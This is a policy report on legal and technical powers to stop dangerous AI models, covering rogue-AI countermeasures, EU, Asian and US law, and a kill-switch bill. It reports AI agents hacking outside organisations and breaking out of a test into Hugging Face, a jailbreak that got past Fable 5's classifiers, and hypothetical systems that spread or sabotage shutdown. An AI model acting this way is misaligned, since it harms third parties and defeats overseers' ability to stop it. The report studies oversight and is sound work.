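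Vermeer (2025) considered a still more extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND. The hypothetical system has spread around the world or is about to, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examined three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

Nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground produce electromagnetic pulses that can overload electronics below. A pulse of 50,000 volts per metre, roughly the maximum strength, would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. One explosion would produce more than three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land at that level would take about 150 explosions.

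Buildings would weaken the pulses, and those that house large computing facilities may offer particularly good protection. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold. The attack could also cripple the power and communications that people need to survive, and other nuclear states could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option is viable.

**An internet shutdown** would be intended to stop the system from spreading and coordinating its copies. The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. A more practical target might be the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden,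 the Netherlands and Japan.

Stored copies of the directory would keep many connections working for about a day. The names are mainly a convenience for people, so losing them might hinder people more than the AI system they were trying to stop. Physically disconnecting the internet would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and many private and satellite links would remain. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt finance, public safety and industrial controls. It would only contain the system, and people would still have to find and remove its copies without using the internet.

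**Other AI programs.** One kind of AI program would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another would search for copies of the system and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue system might itself escape human control, while tight restrictions could make it too weak to succeed. The defending program's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power from scattered machines.

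A capable system may also resist interruption, which makes the results of these measures harder to predict. Vermeer concludes that none is a reliable solution and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with partners before a crisis. Such planning could allow many local and national shut-offs at once, with less damage than a single global measure. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed what emergency plan would suit AI projects and governments as an open research question.

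## Which governments outside the United States can order a model withdrawn?

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, from the European market. The Commission had reported no such order by late November 2026. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found no other binding provision for stopping AI that applies directly to such models. Vietnam, South Korea and China can suspend AI systems or services. Other governments mostly have to use laws written for different purposes.

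Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts apply to a running system. The others suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it.

Seven out of forty makes governments look somewhat weaker than they are. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, as well as voluntary standards and company policies that have no legal force. Perez also counted only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. That leaves out export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026, and data-protection law, which Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023.

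### How the Commission would withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act treats models separately from systems, which are products built on models, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI within their borders (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

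Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The word "request" is misleading because, as Perez notes, a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An order would probably follow five steps:

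1. The AI Office learns of a danger. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and a panel of independent scientists can issue an alert if it suspects a concrete risk to the EU.
2. The Commission sends the provider a formal request for information. It can fine the provider for incorrect or misleading answers.
3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
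4. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk.
5. The Commission requests a measure, and fines the provider if it doesn't comply.

The Commission may be able to skip some of these steps. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures that reduce a risk, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for withdrawal. The dialogue is optional too. On the wording alone, the Commission could order a withdrawal as soon as it considered one "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably challenge an order based on so little investigation.

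The bigger limit is that Article 93 covers only a model's availability on the market. The Commission could use it to withdraw a released model from the European market, but not to switch off a model that a developer is training or using internally.

Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice agree to act before the Commission has to. Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The company must consider the risk that people lose the ability to shut the model down, among others, but it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta hasn't, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

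### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than thirty companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Much of this first effort therefore concerned copyright rather than danger.

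When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations.

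That investigation seems to have consisted of gathering information. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that three days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission could also open investigations. She admitted that it had learned of some incidents from the press.

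*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still collecting information. It also described an open letter asking EU leaders to follow the Commission's requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. On the public record, the Commission had reached the second of the five steps after nearly four months. That is slow compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had to take down Fable 5, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Commission was examining past incidents. The Commission has yet to show that it could act quickly in an emergency.

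The Commission's model-evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". No public evidence shows that this pressure has held back the AI Office, but an order against an American model would be a much bigger provocation than the fine.

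Whether the Act covers the incidents is also disputed. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that its research exemption applies to testing. The Commission evidently disagrees, at least in part, because its first requests asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing.

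### Who can stop an AI system in Europe?

National authorities in the European Union have broad powers over AI systems on paper. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documents.

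None of these articles lets an official shut down a system directly. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk systems so that a person can halt them safely, but that person works for the organisation using the system. Article 26(5) requires the organisation to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed.

A hospital that discovers its diagnostic software is giving dangerous advice must stop using it and alert the supplier and the national authority. Other hospitals can keep using the software until they notice the problem themselves or someone orders a recall. The Act sets a deadline for the supplier to correct the software, but no deadline for the authority to decide whether the supplier must do so.

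Even these duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules that include Articles 14 and 26, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many national authorities aren't ready either. Sixteen member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them, according to a Politico report relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Six, including Austria, Belgium and Hungary, still had not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions.

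### Vietnam, Korea and China

The Asian laws put the power to order a stop in different hands and attach different conditions to it.

| Law | Who can order a stop | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's Law on AI, Article 12 | The responsible state agency | After a serious incident | The AI system |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
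| Korea's Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | The science minister | After an investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The company's supply of the system |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI, Article 21 | Several regulators | If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or in serious cases | The service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI, Article 30 | Several regulators | As in the 2023 rules | The service |

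Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national one. Developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the state can order a suspension or recall without waiting to see whether they do. If the state finds that a system already running when the law took effect in March 2026 risks serious harm, it can also act before any incident. This power lasts only for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. After September 2027 the law appears to require an incident first.

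Korea's emergency shutdown power is the closest thing in law to a kill switch. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that never built it. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency has it and none has a dedicated organisation to carry it out. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into it.

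China's rules are mainly meant to control information. Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it, and regulators usually issue warnings and orders to correct before they suspend a service. The 2026 rules on AI that imitates human companionship go further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. No other law in Perez's survey specifies what to preserve when a system stops.

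### Using laws written for other purposes

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. It also cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. In April the Garante published the changes it wanted, including clearer privacy notices and an age check, and the service returned on 28 April.

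The Garante stopped a foreign company's chatbot within days and set conditions for its return, which most AI-specific laws still don't do. But it could act only because it suspected a breach of data-protection law. It would have no grounds to block a model that was good at hacking but handled personal data lawfully. The block also covered only Italy, and people there could get around it with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

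Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. That month, *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal briefing from the industry group NEPIC, described an MP's attempt to add an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that it was compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. The amendment was still a proposal while the bill went through Parliament.

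Including data centres would give Britain a power that Perez found in no law in force. The word "compromised" clearly covers a system that hackers have taken over, but a company might argue that it doesn't cover a model that becomes dangerous by itself. Britain also has export controls under a 2002 act, but NEPIC notes that these restrict the transfer of technology abroad and wouldn't directly prevent a British company from using a British model.

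### Models developed and hosted abroad

A regulator can't switch off a server in another country, but it can threaten to fine the developer or exclude it from the local market, forbid local organisations to use the model, or have networks block it. China's 2023 rules provide for blocking by letting the internet regulator ask other bodies to take "technical" measures against services from outside the mainland.

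Threats work best on a company that wants to keep selling in the country. Italy could rely on that in 2023, and so could the Commission with the large American developers. But obeying may cost a company more than the maximum fine. If a model's European sales bring in a tenth of a company's revenue, withdrawing it for a year costs more than a single fine of 3 percent of revenue. The Commission would then depend on further penalties, or on the company's reluctance to defy a regulator openly. A developer with no European business has even less reason to comply.

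Even a company that obeyed a European order would probably withdraw the model only in Europe. Anthropic couldn't separate Fable 5's users by nationality, but it is easier to separate users by the country they are in, as OpenAI did in Italy. A European order would therefore leave the model available to Americans, although the American government can take a model away from Europeans.

A regional withdrawal protects people from a product they might use, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It does much less against an agent that attacks European computers from American servers, because the attack doesn't depend on the model being on sale in Europe. NEPIC's briefing raises the same doubt about AI systems that are hosted outside the EU but do harm inside it. In that case, European authorities would need help from the company or the American government.

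Regulators have even fewer options for withdrawing open-weight models. An order to the developer wouldn't remove existing copies, and Perez found no law directed at the websites that distribute models.

### Perez's proposed law

Perez wants the law to require everyone who controls part of an AI agent's operation to keep the ability to stop that part. These parties would agree on a plan before the agent went into use. Anyone who receives a stop order must also be able to check that it is genuine, since a forged one would let an attacker shut the system down.

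In an emergency, the agency that oversees the system could also give orders to cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. Each order would specify the activity to stop, the reasons and the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it, and affected companies could ask for a prompt review. Perez would also give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models, and require organisations that use high-risk AI to report serious incidents to the authority and the supplier at the same time.

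He assumes that some stops will fail, so machines controlled by AI would need a manual stop that anyone nearby can use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI, and some irreversible actions, such as large payments, would be delayed long enough for a person to intervene.

Governments could abuse the emergency power Perez proposes for shutting down computing services, and his time limits and reviews are a reasonable but incomplete safeguard. A harder problem is that the power applies only within one country, while an agent's model, software and tools may run in several. A French or Vietnamese agency could shut down only the parts within its jurisdiction. Perez acknowledges that deployments cross jurisdictions and that voluntary cooperation is unreliable, but he doesn't propose a way for one country to enforce another's stop order.

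The objection applies less to his fallbacks, because a hospital in Hanoi can keep paper records and a manual procedure no matter where its AI supplier runs the model. For a country that hosts neither the developer nor the servers, preparations like these may offer more protection than a legal power to order the model withdrawn.

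## What power does the US government have to stop a model?

The US government stopped two of the world's most capable models in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But Congress has passed no law that says when an official may order a model stopped, what evidence the official needs or how the model can return. Officials have to use powers that Congress created to control exports, direct wartime production or protect consumers, or ask companies to cooperate.

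### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because Fable 5 used the same underlying model, Anthropic relied heavily on the classifiers to keep the public from using these abilities.

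At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

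The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported that they could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and the company later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would in effect end new releases by every frontier developer.

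If Anthropic's tests were sound, the directive denied attackers nothing. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to gain a great deal from the result, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could compare with them. The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the directive. Maldonado relays reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have declined to fix a jailbreak it considered harmless.

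There was still a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A narrow bypass within three days of release might have been an early sign of a wider one. This explains the action against Fable 5 much better than the action against Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. The government has given no public reason for including Mythos 5.

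The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, about 100 by Maldonado's count. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

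Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the repair was a small improvement to a system that government experts already rated highly.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before release, and to provide staff to help test both. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation.

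Maldonado objects that the two sides settled the matter in private letters. They published no standard for what had triggered the directive or what had satisfied the government, so the next company in Anthropic's position will not know what it has to prove.

### An export rule as a stop

The Commerce Department has not published the directive, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated. The department's usual powers over technology come from the Export Administration Regulations. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, "export" under these regulations can include showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States. For some military and weapons-related uses, the department can also tell a single company by letter that an activity needs a licence. Anthropic may have received such a letter, but this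 is a guess without the directive's text.

A court might have questioned whether the models had been exported. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the government would have had to argue that using the service counts as receiving controlled software or technology. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls before any court ruled on this.

The directive applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access as a side effect. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, the next similar directive will leave the model running for Americans. That might be enough when officials fear foreign spies,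 but it would do little about a model that anyone could misuse or one that had begun attacking computers by itself.

The regulations also generally exempt software that its maker has published without restrictions. Export controls can therefore interrupt hosted models, but they usually can't stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model in the same month because the government asked it to. Perez reports that the company complied under protest, and it released the model in early July. No order compelled it to wait, and the government was relying on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined similar arrangements by May 2026.

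A request is quicker than an order, and officials don't need to find a law that authorizes it. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, which may have made the request harder to refuse. But a company that receives a request has no ruling to appeal, and the public may never learn the reasons for it. If the company refuses, the request fails unless the government has a legal power to use instead.

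### Wartime and emergency powers

The Institute for Law & AI's memo examined whether the government could use existing laws to track and license AI chips, training and release. It concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation, although several existing laws might support parts of one. The memo dates from when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, so it is a better guide to the laws themselves than to how the present government would use them.

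The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Officials could use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or to order a company that fails those conditions to put other work ahead of training its model. Either measure could stop training indirectly, because a company needs both chips and available staff to train a frontier model.

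The memo describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely use of the act. No government has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act to get masks and ventilators made sooner, which is closer to its original purpose than stopping a company from making something. Biden's order used another part of the act to demand safety-test results from AI developers, and even that drew complaints that the act concerns production and gives no power to impose restrictions. The act was due to expire in September 2025, so any use of it now also depends on a later extension by Congress.

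The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The president could use it to ban supplying a model to foreign customers, or using a foreign model in the United States. But the act exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 President Trump tried to use it to ban the video app TikTok, and federal judges blocked the ban largely because of those exemptions. A ban on a chatbot that answers questions and writes documents could be challenged on the same grounds. The act is also poorly suited to a danger that starts with an American company and its American users.

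### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can require a company to destroy a model as part of a settlement. In December 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement went further than the FTC's earlier one with Everalbum. It barred Rite Aid from using such systems for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms it had built from them, and to tell outside firms that held them to do the same.

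That last requirement made the deletion harder to check, because Rite Aid could search its own computers but had to rely on other firms to search theirs. Proving that no copy of a frontier model survived would require a record of every copy anyone had made, and the company under investigation would keep that record.

A deletion order also requires a violation of the law. The FTC can act when a company deceives its customers or causes them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A company that gathered its data lawfully, described its model honestly and then found that the model could design a weapon might not have broken this law. FTC cases also usually take months or years, so the agency is better suited to punishing misconduct than to stopping an emergency.

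### What the executive order and state laws leave out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, on advanced AI and security, on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. It doesn't specify who may order a model stopped. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to use their powers under other laws, so it did not rule out the directive. Perez concludes that it didn't supply a legal basis for the directive either. The order's firmest enforcement measure directs prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers.

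Perez finds that state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. The main state measures on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. A state official might learn of a dangerous model within a day, but neither law authorizes the official to order it shut down. The official can seek fines if the company hid the incident or ignored its own published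 plan.

California came close to adopting a stronger rule in 2024. A bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and the copies under their control. The shutdown clause would not have set up an agency with emergency power to order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

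### Constitutional limits

A company that did go to court could challenge the government on constitutional grounds. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who both support strong restrictions on dangerous AI, examined how courts might treat two policies: requiring government approval before a company trains or releases a model, and classifying AI research as secret. They concluded that well-drafted restrictions could survive in court, though some would face serious trouble.

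The First Amendment protects speech, so the government's power to stop a model depends heavily on which parts of an AI system count as speech. Mark and Scher think that it probably covers the algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but not the weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without an export licence. A district court treated his program as speech, but the appeals court did not extend that view to object code, the version of a program that only a computer reads. Weights look more like object code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, and it doesn't bind other courts.

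A developer could answer that the weights determine its model's output, and that it trained the model to express particular values in a particular tone. On this view, a trained model is more like an edited magazine than a machine part. Mark and Scher also accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model's help, so users might complain of losing a means of expression.

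These arguments seem weak against a stop based on a model's hacking ability, because the government would be objecting to what the model can do to computers, not to any opinion. They would be much stronger if officials had withdrawn a model because they disliked its political answers. A court can only tell these cases apart if it knows the government's reasons, so a directive like the one in June is risky to defend as well as unfair to the company.

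The second difficulty is prior restraint, the legal term for government action that blocks speech before anyone publishes it. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if it has enough procedural protection. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring the censor to decide quickly and give the film's owner prompt access to a court.

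Classifying private research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper describing a more efficient way to train models may help someone build a dangerous system years later, but that threat is neither direct nor immediate. Mark and Scher say the best precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which made certain nuclear research secret. That precedent also has a practical weakness: in 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The government may therefore find it legally easier to stop a model than to stop the spread of methods for building another.

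Federal agencies also need authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI would need a new statute.

TikTok's history suggests that a ban is more likely to survive in court if Congress has passed a law than if the executive acts alone. The executive lost in court in 2020 when it acted alone over security fears. In 2024, over similar fears, Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the court's reasoning relied heavily on Chinese control of the app, and Anthropic is not under Chinese control. The case also shows that having the legal power to stop something doesn't guarantee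 it will be stopped, since President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law.

The government's best reply is that Congress has given it wide powers over exports and emergencies, and that judges are reluctant to second-guess it on national security. That might be enough to defend a temporary order about foreign users, but it would be less convincing if officials used the same powers to decide, year after year, which models Americans may use.

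The last constitutional question is due process, the duty to follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person or company is entitled to. Mark and Scher discuss this under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states; the Fifth imposes a similar duty on the federal government. They consider the legal risk small but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has only applied for approval has less to lose than one with a product already on sale.

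Fable 5 was on sale, and Anthropic had no chance to respond before the directive took effect. The lack of a prior hearing might not by itself have made the directive unlawful. Courts have long let officials seize spoiled food before hearing the owner's objections, and the same reasoning would apply to a model that was causing continuing harm. The case for skipping the hearing is weaker when the evidence is a single report that the company could have examined in a day or two.

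Mark and Scher worry as much about speed as about rights. An agency normally has to propose a rule, invite comments and answer them, which can take longer than developing a new model. A statute could let agencies make rules faster, but each shortcut removes some of the procedure that would help a rule survive in court.

### Asking judges for a halt

State governments and campaigners have asked judges to stop AI development rather than wait for Congress to act. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that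 ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

The broadest case began on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofit groups sued five developers in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. The groups want a court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or comfort. Their evidence includes public statements by the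 companies' leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

A judge can order a company to stop an activity, and Perez's count of past incidents includes 41 court orders that stopped an AI system. Most of those orders concerned a particular system already in use. The nonprofits are asking for an order against models that don't yet exist, based partly on harm that hasn't happened. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair-practices law must also show that they have lost money or property, and fear of a future catastrophe doesn't qualify. That requirement doesn't apply to public prosecutors, so the states have an easier path. Even so, a judge would have to decide what counts as a model that shares human values, and the companies' own researchers can't yet reliably measure whether a model does.

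### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The sponsors describe it in Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) as a law for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The official record lists U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917. The details here come from the 13 July draft.

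The bill applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The secretary of homeland security could also require milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

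An emergency would proceed as follows:

1. A "covered incident" occurs. The model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that nobody intended, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.
2. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and orders a proportionate response.
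3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the weights and operating records, tells users and confirms that it has complied.
4. Officials check through audits, inspections or technical data.
5. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

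According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would not be able to shut down a model themselves, because the company would still carry out the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, whereas the FTC's deletion orders require companies to delete them.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay for some time. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which might matter more to such a company than the fine.

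The definitions leave large gaps. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so on a literal reading the bill might not cover a company with a three-day-old model like Fable 5. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that. Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar problem, because the company isn't offering them to anyone.

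The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a lawyer could argue that even this attack wouldn't count. The government could answer that the draft defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as work in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that covers any incident in which a model under test affects outside computers.

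PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the sponsors also cited the June directive when they introduced the bill. Yet the bill probably wouldn't have authorised that directive, because Homeland Security could act only after a covered incident. Amazon's researchers had tricked Fable 5 into answering, but the model had done no serious harm and hadn't resisted anybody. Officials who feared a jailbreak would still have to use export controls. The draft also sets no rules for when an order expires or what a company must show to end it, which were the main things missing in June.

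Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole approach in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a break-in, and he expects companies to do the minimum the rules require when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His doubt about speed is fair, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident and the secretary must consult two other officials before acting. His worry about minimum standards is less persuasive, because a company has little commercial reason to build a better shutdown system than its rivals.

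*Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. The draft is dated eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, which counts against this.

### Two other plans for federal law

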